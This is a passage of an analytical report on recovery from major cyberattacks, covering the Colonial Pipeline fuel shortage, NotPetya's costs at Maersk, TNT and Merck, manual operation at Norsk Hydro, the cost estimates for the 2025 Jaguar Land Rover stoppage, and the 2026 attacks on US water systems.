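Drivers' fuel purchases from Virginia to Florida rose by more than 40 percent, according to WTOP's *America's gas panic has a long history* (2021). If demand stayed that high, the terminal's eight-day supply would last only 5.7 days, leaving it empty for 5.3 days instead of three. In practice the surge would fade sooner, since people with full tanks don't need to buy more. But a short surge is enough to empty a filling station, which holds far less than a terminal.

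The extra fuel goes into the tanks of drivers who may not need it that week. If 10 million drivers each bought five gallons more than usual, they would take 50 million gallons, more than Colonial delivered in the first four days of the shutdown.

Evidence suggests that panic buying caused much of the fuel shortage. The Department of Energy expected widespread effects if the shutdown lasted beyond May 12. But by May 11 more than 1,000 stations had run out of fuel, mainly because of panic buying, according to analysts cited by Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan (2021) of the Associated Press. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, describes hoarding in the southwest of the state, where the shutdown had not disrupted supplies.

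The region as a whole also had plenty of gasoline. A week before the attack, the Lower Atlantic states had 23.8 million barrels in stock, more than nine times the volume of all fuels that Colonial can carry in a day. Some of that gasoline would have been in the wrong place or hard to pump out, so local shortages were still possible.

Some places did depend on Colonial's fuel. The pipeline supplied more than 70 percent of the transportation fuel in Georgia, Tennessee, Virginia and the Carolinas. Nashville had no other source at the time, because a closed river lock limited fuel barges. The only comparable pipeline was much smaller and already nearly full. In places like these, some stations would probably have run dry even without panic buying.

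Shortages were worst around the time of the restart and after it. On the morning of May 12, 71 percent of stations in Charlotte and 72 percent in Raleigh had no gasoline, according to a situation report posted by Randolph County (2021) in North Carolina. In Washington, D.C., the share of stations without gasoline rose from 79 to 88 percent by May 14, according to RFE/RL's *Fuel Shortages Spread To U.S. Capital After Pipeline Cyberattack* (2021). On May 17, an analyst still only hoped that drivers in the affected areas could fill up without searching for gasoline by Memorial Day, two weeks later, according to Good Morning America.

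Late deliveries and panic buying would both produce the late peak, so it does not show which mattered more. *Communicating Scarcity* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study, concludes that hoarding prolonged the shortages after service returned. It also rejects the idea that buyers were simply irrational. A driver who sees others emptying the local station has good reason to fill up before it runs out.

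Poor information made this worse. Colonial had said it hoped to "substantially" restore service by the end of the week. In PBS's *Panic buying is driving the fuel shortage after Colonial Pipeline hack*, the oil analyst Tom Kloza said this could mean Friday or Sunday, and anything from half to 80 percent of the normal flow. He thought the uncertainty had hurt. A company that is unsure of its own systems can't promise a date, but it could say which areas will get fuel first and how many days of fuel they have left.

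### Prices and emergency waivers

During the shutdown, the average US gasoline price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014, but the closure caused only a small part of the rise. Demand was already growing as the country came out of the pandemic. To isolate the shutdown's effect, the economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria compared price changes in affected cities with those elsewhere over the same days. They found that the shutdown raised prices in affected areas by about 4 cents a gallon, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). Prices barely responded until the end of the shutdown. Most of the increase came after the pipeline reopened, and it persisted, perhaps partly because batches of fuel arrived late.

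If buyers paid 4 cents more per gallon on 100 million gallons a day, the increase cost them $4 million daily, nearly as much as the ransom. Much of that was a transfer from drivers to fuel sellers. But the price increase does not reflect a large part of the harm, because a driver who waits in line for an hour and finds no gasoline pays nothing at the pump.

Federal and state governments tried to bring in more fuel by relaxing their rules. By May 9, the federal government had let fuel truckers in 17 states and Washington, D.C., drive longer hours. Several governors raised weight limits for tanker trucks, and the Environmental Protection Agency let stations sell gasoline that did not meet the usual seasonal standards. The Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident* also lists a pause in enforcing some staff qualification and testing rules for pipelines, which presumably made it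 easier to find people to operate the pipeline manually.

These measures probably helped some towns, but trucks could not replace the pipeline. If each truck carried 8,500 gallons, moving 100 million gallons a day would take almost 12,000 loads. Many of those trips would be much longer than a tanker's usual run from a terminal to a filling station. Federal officials were also watching whether there would be enough drivers licensed to haul fuel.

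Help by sea came even later. The Jones Act generally requires ships carrying goods between US ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed, which limits how many tankers can move fuel from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast. According to S&P Global, the government was still only offering to review exemption requests on May 12. It approved two, but any extra tanker would have had to load, sail and unload, so it would have arrived after the pipeline restarted.

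Routes that already exist seem to help more. Chicago Booth's *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm* describes research on earlier disruptions, in which prices rose much less in cities beyond Greensboro because they could also get fuel in other ways, including through another pipeline. Waivers can let existing trucks and ships carry more, but they can't provide an inland city with a port or a second pipeline during a shortage.

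## NotPetya and the rebuilding of company networks

Colonial had good backups and needed only some of its computers to restart the pipeline. The companies hit by NotPetya in June 2017 lost far more. NotPetya was a malicious program that spread through company networks and made the contents of computers unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes needed to unlock the files (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, *Pirates without Borders*, 2020).

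Russian military intelligence made NotPetya to attack Ukraine. They hid it in an update to accounting software that companies in Ukraine use for their taxes. It spread abroad through multinationals with Ukrainian offices and damaged computers in at least 65 countries, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025).

None of NotPetya's best-known victims had to wait for a custom-built machine like a transformer, so their recoveries show how long a clean rebuild takes when a company loses most of its computers at once.

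### How Maersk got back to work

Maersk, a Danish group, handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. When its systems began to fail, technology chief Adam Banks ordered staff to shut down the whole network, which took six to eight hours. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

Maersk's internet phones had failed too, so staff set up WhatsApp groups and tracked cargo with Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Workers at Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey used paper documents, and a terminal in South Florida stopped accepting containers at first. Even so, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that volume had fallen by only 20 percent while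 the company worked without its computers.

Fortune (2017) reported when bookings and terminals reopened. Banks described the later stages in two talks, one of which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *#GartnerSEC* (2019).

| Days after the attack | What Maersk had restored |
|---|---|
| 3 | Online bookings |
| 5 | Some operations at every terminal |
| 9 | The directory of users and computers |
| 14 | All global applications |
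| 28 | All laptops |
| About 90 | The whole business |

Full recovery therefore took about 30 times as long as reopening online bookings.

Snabe gave a shorter, more famous figure for Maersk's recovery. He said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He thought such a job would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. But in Banks's timeline, staff built just 2,000 laptops between days four and nine, and finished the rest after four weeks. Ten days is probably closer to how long Maersk took to rebuild the core of its network.

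If Banks is right, the work sped up from about 330 laptops a day (2,000 in six days) to more than 2,200 a day (another 43,000 by day 28). Maersk managed this partly by designing one clean version of Windows and training sales and support staff to install it. It planned to send the software to its offices on USB sticks, but no store had enough. Instead, Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Deloitte sent the software over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied it to sticks.

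Microsoft had found a way to unlock the damaged computers, but only one at a time. Banks believes that rebuilding them instead saved eight to ten days.

He also says that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own staff of 2,000. Deloitte puts its team at just over 130, so either IBM sent nearly all the others or the 10,000 figure is wrong. Maersk clearly had a lot of help, and it borrowed more engineers from companies the attack had missed. But other victims wanted help too, and some had already called Microsoft's chief executive by the time Banks phoned him that day.

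Maersk estimated that the attack reduced its profit by $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge* (2017). Its shipping line carried 2.5 percent less cargo in the third quarter because of the recovery work, and its cost per container rose by 3.9 percent, according to a company statement published by UK Haulier (2017). The drop roughly fits Snabe's account, since ten days at 20 percent below normal would reduce a quarter's cargo by about 2 percent.

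Banks has given higher figures. In 2019 he put lost revenue at $350 million, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019). In 2025 he gave a figure of $700 million, not counting lost revenue. The $350 million could be right, since lost revenue can exceed lost profit. The $700 million is hard to reconcile with the company's results, which are the better source.

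### The copy in Lagos

A reinstalled PC is of little use in a large company without the company's directory, which lists every user and computer and what each may open. Maersk used Microsoft's version, Active Directory. NotPetya had not damaged Maersk's mainframes and data storage, so most of its data was probably safe. But employees and servers could not access the data normally until the directory worked, and the index to the backups was on a wrecked machine.

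Maersk had about 150 servers holding copies of the directory, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*. Keeping copies around the world protects a company against a fire in one office, but not against a program that can reach them all. The only intact copy was in Lagos, Nigeria, where a power cut had taken the server offline. (The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana, but Maersk's executives say Lagos.) A local administrator removed the hard drive and left with it on the company jet.

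Maersk's executives disagree about what would have happened without the drive. Banks says it saved up to four weeks. Andy Powell, the head of security, called it the only reason Maersk could recover, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks's estimate seems more plausible, because staff could have slowly re-entered users and permissions by hand.

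Losing 20 percent of revenue for another four weeks would still have cost Maersk about $490 million, based on its third-quarter revenue of $8.06 billion, or about $88 million a day. The loss could have been larger, because technical staff were already working 20-hour days and customers might have given up waiting.

If each of Maersk's 150 servers had a 1 percent chance of being offline when NotPetya struck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would survive was 78 percent. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance, it was 14 percent. A company with many offices in places with unreliable power might therefore have a fair chance of keeping a copy of its directory by accident, while one with very reliable servers probably would not. Powell advised companies to keep backups offline on purpose and test them. He also said that nine days was too long to restore a directory and that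 companies should aim for 24 hours, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

Maersk was also fortunate that NotPetya did not come back. The company had strengthened its new version of Windows before installing it widely, which made a repeat less likely. But suppose the malware had returned on day nine and erased everything rebuilt so far. If Maersk had kept a second copy of the Lagos drive offline, it might have restored the directory again by day 18. If it had connected its only copy and lost it, the restoration would have taken until about day 46, adding the four weeks given by Banks. Copying the drive first would have taken a few hours at most.

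### Why recovery differed between companies

TNT Express, a European parcel carrier that FedEx bought in 2016, also used the Ukrainian tax software. By July 17, 20 days after the attack, all of its depots were open, but staff were doing much of the work by hand and customers faced widespread delays. FedEx (2017) could not say when service would return to normal, and warned that TNT might never recover some of its systems and data. On September 19, day 84, FedEx reported that the company had restored nearly all of its critical systems. TNT's volume, revenue and profit were still below their earlier levels.

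TNT looks much slower than Maersk partly because people compare its 12 weeks with Maersk's ten days. Banks puts Maersk's full recovery at three months, about the same as TNT's 12 weeks, although TNT still had work to do by then. The companies differed more in how well they could trade in the meantime.

Companies can handle shipping containers on paper more easily than parcels. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to fill in a form by hand. If a container holds 2,000 boxes for one customer, a shipping line might need only one form. A parcel carrier delivering the same boxes to 2,000 addresses would need 2,000 forms, or 167 hours of work. International parcels also have to clear customs. CEP-Research's *TNT cyberattack reduces FedEx Express Q1 earnings by 300 million* (2017) reports that TNT's domestic services in Europe recovered sooner than its international ones, and that FedEx blamed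 complicated clearance systems for the difference.

Specialized software also slowed TNT down. Maersk could install the same version of Windows on tens of thousands of PCs, but TNT had systems built for particular customers and had to restore each separately. It was still restoring some in September, hoping to finish before the busy season. FedEx's own network was unharmed and carried some of TNT's parcels, which helped customers but could not speed up the restoration.

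NotPetya disrupted manufacturing, research and sales at Merck, an American drug company, which could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. A shipping line can move a delayed container the following week, but a drug factory that loses weeks of production has to make up those batches on top of its normal output. It also has to keep detailed records of each batch, so it can't just switch to handwritten notes when its computers fail. Partly because of the shutdown, Merck borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile to supply patients, and then had to replace them.

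Merck put its losses for 2017 at about $670 million, more than twice Maersk's. WPP, a British advertising group, lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems. That separation presumably limited how far the malware spread and left fewer computers to rebuild.

### Losses passed on to customers

Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly and whose trading partners they could trace. Together these companies reported losses of $1.8 billion. Two of them separated repair costs from lost sales, and in both cases repairs were less than half of the loss. The food company Mondelez lost $180 million, including $84 million for restoring systems and investigating the attack. Nuance, which sold dictation software to hospitals, lost $92 million, including $24 million for restoration.

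To find out what happened to other businesses, Crosignani and colleagues used a database of trading relationships, which listed 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared the annual profits of each customer and supplier from 2014 to 2018 with those of companies of about the same size, in the same country and industry, that had no trading link to the eight.

Suppose two American companies make medical equipment, but only one ships with Maersk. Before the attack, both earn profits equal to 6 percent of their assets. Afterwards, Maersk's customer earns 4.5 percent and the other company, which has no link to the attack, earns 5.8 percent. The customer's profit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points and the other company's fell by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the attack is the difference, 1.3 points.

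Crosignani and colleagues found this average effect for customers, equal to about a quarter of a typical company's profits. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. They found no clear loss among suppliers, who may have kept delivering to the companies hit by the attack or sold to someone else. They also found no losses among the customers' own customers.

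Customers that could buy elsewhere were hurt much less. Profits fell by 2.9 points among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the attacked company's industry, and hardly changed among those with five or more. Customers covered their losses with cash and with bank credit at higher interest rates, and did not cut jobs or investment. But the disruption was short and came during an economic expansion, and banks might lend less freely after an attack that damaged the whole economy.

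Customers also looked for new suppliers within six months, and by the following year they were more likely than usual to have dropped the supplier that the attack had disrupted. A victim may therefore never regain some of its lost business, even after it has rebuilt every computer.

The study's best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies themselves lost. This total does not seem to follow from the estimated effect, because it appears to confuse a percentage of assets with a percentage of profits. According to the averages in the 2020 version, the affected customers owned about $9.1 trillion in assets and earned about $560 billion a year. A loss of 1.3 percent of their assets would be $118 billion, while 1.3 percent of their profits is $7.3 billion. Crosignani and colleagues repeated the fourfold figure in the peer-reviewed version of 2023.

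The larger number is also hard to believe, because it would mean that some of the world's biggest companies lost about a fifth of their profits when one supplier was in trouble for a few weeks. The study gives each customer equal weight, so heavy losses among smaller companies could produce the same average even if the biggest companies lost little. The study is good evidence that customers suffered, especially those with few alternatives, but multiplying a victim's losses by four would be a poor way to estimate its customers' losses.

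### The $10 billion estimate

Most accounts of NotPetya put its total cost at $10 billion. *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2022), a student paper that draws on the journalist Andy Greenberg's work, traces the figure to the White House. The White House does not appear to have published a breakdown, so it is unclear which victims the figure covers or whether it includes their customers' losses. Some later reports treat $10 billion as an upper limit. For example, *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), a study for insurers by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, says estimates ran "as high as" $10 billion.

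The insurance industry's losses from NotPetya had reached an estimated $3 billion, according to Artemis, a news service that covers insurance. FedEx had no insurance for the attack, so the full cost must have been higher.

The eight companies' $1.8 billion also leaves out Ukrainian victims, private companies, hospitals and government agencies. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the worst-case cost to Ukraine at 0.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $550 million. Reported losses can also grow for years. FedEx first disclosed $300 million and later about $400 million, but Verisk, an insurance data company, found an economic impact of about $1 billion.

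The study's $7.3 billion and the eight companies' $1.8 billion add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure, but this may well be a coincidence, given the doubts about the $7.3 billion. The evidence supports a total above $3 billion and is compatible with $10 billion, but it isn't enough to determine where in that range the true cost lies.

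## Factories without their computers

Shipping companies could move some of their cargo with pen and paper after NotPetya, but factories also have to control machines. When the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro lost its network in March 2019, it kept most of its production going by hand. The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its own network after an attack in late August 2025 and made no cars for about five weeks.

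### Norsk Hydro goes manual

Attackers locked computers across Hydro's worldwide network on March 19, 2019, and demanded a ransom, which Hydro refused to pay. The company isolated all its plants and switched them to manual procedures, according to Gallin (2020) in Reinsurance News. At some plants, staff worked from printed orders, and retired colleagues came back to help them run the equipment by hand.

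The effect on output varied between Hydro's five divisions. Eight days after the attack, the energy division and the one that produces bauxite and alumina (the raw materials for aluminum) were running normally, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. The smelting and rolling divisions were also producing normally, but with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which makes long parts such as window frames by pushing heated aluminum through a shaped opening, had lost much of its production.

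Output figures for that division appeared almost daily, in updates such as Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) and *Update on cyber attack March 28*. The earliest and latest figures below come from Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019) and the commodity news service Argus.

| Date (2019) | Extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems unit |
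|---|---|---|
| March 21–22 | 50% (whole division) | No separate figure |
| March 25 | 60% (whole division) | No separate figure |
| March 26 | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| March 27 | 70–80% | 20% |
| March 28 | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| Next update | 85% | About 60% |

Building Systems, the slowest to recover, accounted for only 5.5 percent of the division's shipments in 2018, according to Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusions production back to 70%–80% rate* (2019). It may have taken longer because an order for a building's windows and doors can include many different parts, while an extrusion press can make the same shape for hours.

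By day 17 most of Hydro's plants were at or near normal output, but billing, invoicing and reporting were still delayed, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5* (2019). According to Hydro's *Cyber attack*, staff had to check, clean and restore every PC and server in the company.

Hydro's costs give a rough idea of how long full recovery took. Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300 million to 350 million kroner, or about $40 million, according to AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. It estimated 550 million to 650 million kroner for the first half of the year in its third-quarter report, and 650 million to 750 million for the full year in *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets*. Using the midpoints, the attack cost 325 million kroner in the first full week, about 20 million a week from then until the end of June,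 and about 4 million a week after that. Full recovery therefore probably took at least three months, compared with two and a half weeks for output.

The Hydro division sold 333,000 tonnes in the first quarter, 8 percent less than a year earlier, according to Argus' *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*. The drop of 29,000 tonnes, a little more than a normal week's shipments, is a rough guide to how much production Hydro lost, though weaker demand may account for some of it.

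The attack's total cost equaled about a fifth of Hydro's underlying operating profit for 2019, which was 3.36 billion kroner according to Hydro's *Annual Report 2019*. By the end of that year, the company had recorded 220 million kroner in insurance compensation, less than a third of that cost.

### Jaguar Land Rover stops

JLR normally makes about 1,000 cars a day in Britain (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). After a cyberattack, it shut down its systems as a precaution (JLR, 2026, *Annual Report 2026*), which left its highly automated production lines unable to run (Lidhoo and Thakkar, 2025, *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss*).

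JLR restored some business systems before it restarted the factories. By September 25 it was again processing large numbers of supplier invoices, and the center that sends out spare parts was returning to full operation, according to the company's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Production restarted in stages from October 8 and returned to normal in mid-November, about 11 weeks after it stopped.

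JLR has published few technical details, so it isn't clear whether the attackers reached its OT. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, thought serious effects on OT were unlikely because production restarted in October. If so, the factories stood idle because JLR could not trust or use its computers. The Colonial Pipeline shut down for the same basic reason, but JLR's factories were idle for nearly seven times as long.

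### How the £1.9 billion estimate was built

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It modeled the losses of JLR, its suppliers and its dealers from information available on October 17, and JLR did not confirm the inputs. The estimate excludes JLR's overseas operations and any ransom. The insurance industry funds the center (Sharecast News, 2025).

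The calculation starts with a fully stopped week, in which JLR made almost 5,000 fewer cars in Britain. It lost £108 million that week, or about £21,600 per car, in profit and in fixed costs such as rent and most wages, which continue during a stoppage. The center counted five such weeks, then assumed that output would rise steadily from zero on October 8 to normal in early January. A steady rise from zero loses half the normal output, so those 12.7 weeks count as about 6.4 lost weeks.

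In fact, JLR reported normal production by mid-November. Using that date shortens the second part of the calculation considerably.

| | Center's assumption | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks fully stopped | 5 | 5 |
| Production back to normal | Early January | Mid-November |
| Lost weeks during the restart | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| JLR's loss at £108 million a week | £1.2 billion | £0.8 billion |

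The center applied the same production assumptions to the suppliers. If the whole estimate shrank in proportion, it would fall to about £1.3 billion. The center does not appear to have published a revision, and news reports still cited its original figures in the fall of 2026.

There are reasons not to reduce the estimate that far. Reopening factories sooner doesn't reduce the cost of rebuilding computers. The center also assumed JLR would run at 120 percent of normal for three months to catch up, though it said this had little effect on the total. Sales show no clear sign of such a surge. JLR sold 95,300 cars to dealers from January to March 2026, still 14.5 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to JLR (2026), though it was also phasing out old Jaguar models.

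JLR's accounts provide a separate check on its share of the loss. From July to September, the company recorded £196 million of costs from the attack (JLR, 2025), and it recorded another £64 million in the next quarter (JLR, 2026). Car Dealer Magazine understood that the first figure included the cost of consultants but not lost sales.

Over those two quarters, JLR's result before tax and one-off items was £1.7 billion worse than a year earlier. Much of that had other causes, including US tariffs and a weak Chinese market. Profit had already fallen by about £350 million in the quarter before the attack, and it was down £417 million in January to March, after production had recovered (JLR 2026). Allowing £400 million a quarter for these other problems leaves about £0.9 billion attributable to the attack. Adding the £260 million of direct costs brings the total to nearly £1.2 billion.

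This figure is rough and covers JLR worldwide. Some of the profit was delayed rather than lost, because dealers ran down their stocks and JLR's order book grew during the stoppage. Still, the figure suggests that £1.3 billion may be too low for JLR and all the other British companies combined. An estimate between £1.3 billion and £1.9 billion seems reasonable.

### Suppliers and the loan guarantee

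JLR itself bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, according to National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*. More than 5,000 other organizations lost the remaining sum of less than £950 million, an average of less than £190,000 each. Their losses varied widely, since a small company that makes parts only for JLR could lose nearly all its income.

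JLR has almost 1,000 direct suppliers, which buy from thousands of others. The Cyber Monitoring Centre found that suppliers had cut pay, asked staff to make up lost hours later and in some cases laid people off. At least one supplier took out a personally backed loan to keep going. In estimating the cost of the attack, the center assumed that the important suppliers would stay solvent, so a wave of bankruptcies would have pushed the cost above its estimate.

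The UK government responded by guaranteeing most of a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR. If JLR failed to repay, the government would cover most of the lenders' losses (teiss, *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover costs company £1.9 billion, says CMC*). But JLR had already arranged £2 billion of other borrowing on September 22. It had not drawn any of the guaranteed loan by June 30, 2026 (JLR, 2026).

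The guarantee may have reassured banks and suppliers, but the loan went unused, so it gave suppliers no cash. JLR separately set up a £500 million scheme that paid qualifying suppliers when it scheduled production, rather than later. On October 7, the day before the restart, a metalworking trade body warned that companies further down the chain had little prospect of short-term help, according to Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce's *JLR support package not rolled out quickly enough for suppliers* (2025). After an attack on many manufacturers at once, a government would probably have to pay or lend to small suppliers directly to keep them in business.

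### What lets a plant run by hand

A plant needs safety systems that work without the network before anyone can run it by hand. A relief valve that opens mechanically when pressure gets too high will still work, and so will an emergency stop button wired directly to a motor. If the equipment that prevents an explosion depends on a controller the intruder may have changed, the plant should stay shut until engineers have tested the controller. In 2017 attackers tampered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down.

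The process also has to change slowly enough for a person to read a gauge, decide what to do and turn a valve. Several tonnes of molten aluminum cool gradually, so an operator who checks the temperature every few minutes can keep it within limits. Operators also have a strong reason to keep a smelter running, because the metal in its cells can solidify if the power is out for several hours.

Product variety also makes it harder to run a factory without computers. A press operator making one shape all morning needs only one sheet of instructions, but a car factory may build 1,000 cars a day in different colors and versions. Suppose each car has 30 parts that vary, and a clerk needs 30 seconds to look up and write down each one. That takes 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. A large factory could find 31 people, but if they made one mistake in every 1,000 entries,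 30 parts a day would be wrong. Suppliers would also need the lists early enough to deliver the parts in the right order.

Staff also have to remember how to run the machines by hand. Hydro, like Colonial, relied on experienced people for this, and it could call some back from retirement.

Finally, workers need current orders, machine settings and delivery addresses on paper before the attack. A factory can print these every week for very little money. Almost any manufacturer can do some tasks with paper alone, and the Japanese brewer Asahi processed orders this way after an attack in 2025.

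Some processes can't run by hand however well a company prepares. A chemical reaction that can get out of control in seconds needs automatic control, and so do most steps in making computer chips. Robots on a car body line place welds faster and more precisely than a person could, and a modern car needs software installed before it can leave the factory. For drug makers such as Merck, the obstacle to working by hand is record-keeping.

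Many plants might still run by hand at half speed, or make only their most common products, if their machines have local controls. Estimates of recovery time should therefore account for how much each industry could produce by hand. Treating every factory as either open or closed would miss most of what Hydro achieved.

### The cost of a lost week

JLR lost £108 million (about $140 million) a week during its five-week stoppage, about three and a half times the roughly $40 million Hydro lost in its first full week. Analysts cited by Reuters put JLR's loss at only about £50 million a week, probably because they counted fewer of its costs.

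The main reason for the difference is that Hydro never stopped completely. Four of its divisions stayed at or near normal output, and the fifth was running at half its usual rate within two or three days. If costs rise in proportion to lost output, stopping the fifth division completely would have cost roughly 650 million kroner a week, twice the actual cost, and stopping the whole company would have cost far more.

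The two figures also measure different things. Hydro's figure covers its own losses, including the cost of the response, but not any losses among its customers and suppliers. The £108 million leaves out JLR's response costs. Suppliers and dealers may have lost almost as much again, so a week of stopped production at JLR could have cost the UK about £200 million.

A metal producer's suppliers also have less to fear from an attack like Hydro's than a carmaker's suppliers do. A smelter mostly needs alumina and electricity, and it keeps buying both if it can run by hand. A stopped car factory needs no seats, wheels or wiring until the line restarts, so the companies that make them have to stop too.

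If JLR had built cars at half its normal rate during those five weeks, it might have saved about £270 million, and its suppliers would have kept some of their orders.

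## Restoring drinking water and wastewater service

Water utilities can run much of their equipment by hand, as Hydro did at its plants, and most keep a tank of treated water to draw on while they repair the pumps. Manual operation and stored water both helped in Minnesota on July 26 and 27, 2026, when a coordinated cyberattack hit the OT of more than 30 community water systems.

### The attacks of July 2026

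In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator noticed one Monday morning that the well was not refilling the water tower. The mayor said the well had power but no working controls, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours, but no taps ran dry, because the tower usually holds enough for two days.

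McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, gives a slightly different account, in which workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. They may have done both. Full recovery took much longer. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reports that on August 4, eight days later, the plant was still off the internet and staff had to go there to change the treatment.

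Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 lift stations, which raise sewage so that it can flow downhill. The city disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the sites by hand. It had communications back by Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune (2026). South St. Paul also ran its water system by hand, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency to speed its response.

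Only those four cities have been named publicly, because the state classified the others as "nonpublic", according to WNOV (2026). At the end of July, state officials told The Hacker News that they were still working out how many systems had been disrupted. Some of the unnamed towns may have recovered more slowly than Braham.

The attacks extended beyond Minnesota, and by July 30 utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not operate it. Some systems lost pressure or flooded. CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations" but did not say how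 long these lasted.

CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 systems in July. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) notes that attackers did not necessarily get into every system they targeted. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a tally by the Washington think tank CSIS, which lists 55 attacks in nine states. CSIS rated all but one as low or medium-low in severity.

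Officials mostly suspect Iran, which has been at war with the United States since February 2026. US intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to be linked to the Guards, claimed responsibility, but that Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate what they have done.

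By late August, the US government had not publicly named an attacker. In November, NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) reported that officials and experts believed Iran was responsible. According to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*, the homeland security secretary told Congress that month that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had targeted the water sector, among others. This was a broad statement about the war, not a formal finding on the July attacks.

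### From restored pressure to safe water

The one attack that CSIS rated as medium shut down a pump station in Georgia. This was apparently the failure in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, where some customers had low pressure or no water from about 1 a.m. on July 27. Crews restored pressure within about three hours, but the water authority did not lift its boil-water advisory until July 28, at least 23 hours after the failure began (Williams, 2026, *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*).

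The delay comes from the risk of contamination when pipes lose pressure. Normal pressure pushes water out through small cracks and loose joints in the mains, but when it drops, untreated groundwater can seep in and dirty water can be drawn back from buildings. The utility can't see whether this has happened, so whatever caused the pressure loss, it has to assume the water is unsafe until tests show otherwise. In 2025 a computer problem shut down a water system shared by three Minneapolis suburbs and led to a boil-water advisory, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025).

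Crews start by repairing the leak or restarting the pump. They refill the pipes slowly, because trapped air and sudden surges can cause more breaks, and then open hydrants to flush out stale or dirty water. If dirt may have entered a main, they also disinfect it with a strong dose of chlorine and flush it again. Technicians then take water samples around the network, and a laboratory incubates them to see whether coliform bacteria grow. Coliforms live in soil and feces, so finding them suggests that more dangerous germs may have got in too.

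The times below are rough ranges for a single local failure. Utilities often skip the disinfection step when no pipe has broken.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Restart a pump or repair a main | 3 hours to 2 days |
| Refill pipes and tanks | A few hours to several days |
| Flush | A few hours to a day |
| Disinfect a contaminated main | A few hours to a day |
| Take samples | 2 to 6 hours |
| Wait for cultures | 18 to 24 hours |
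| Review the results and lift the notice | A few hours |

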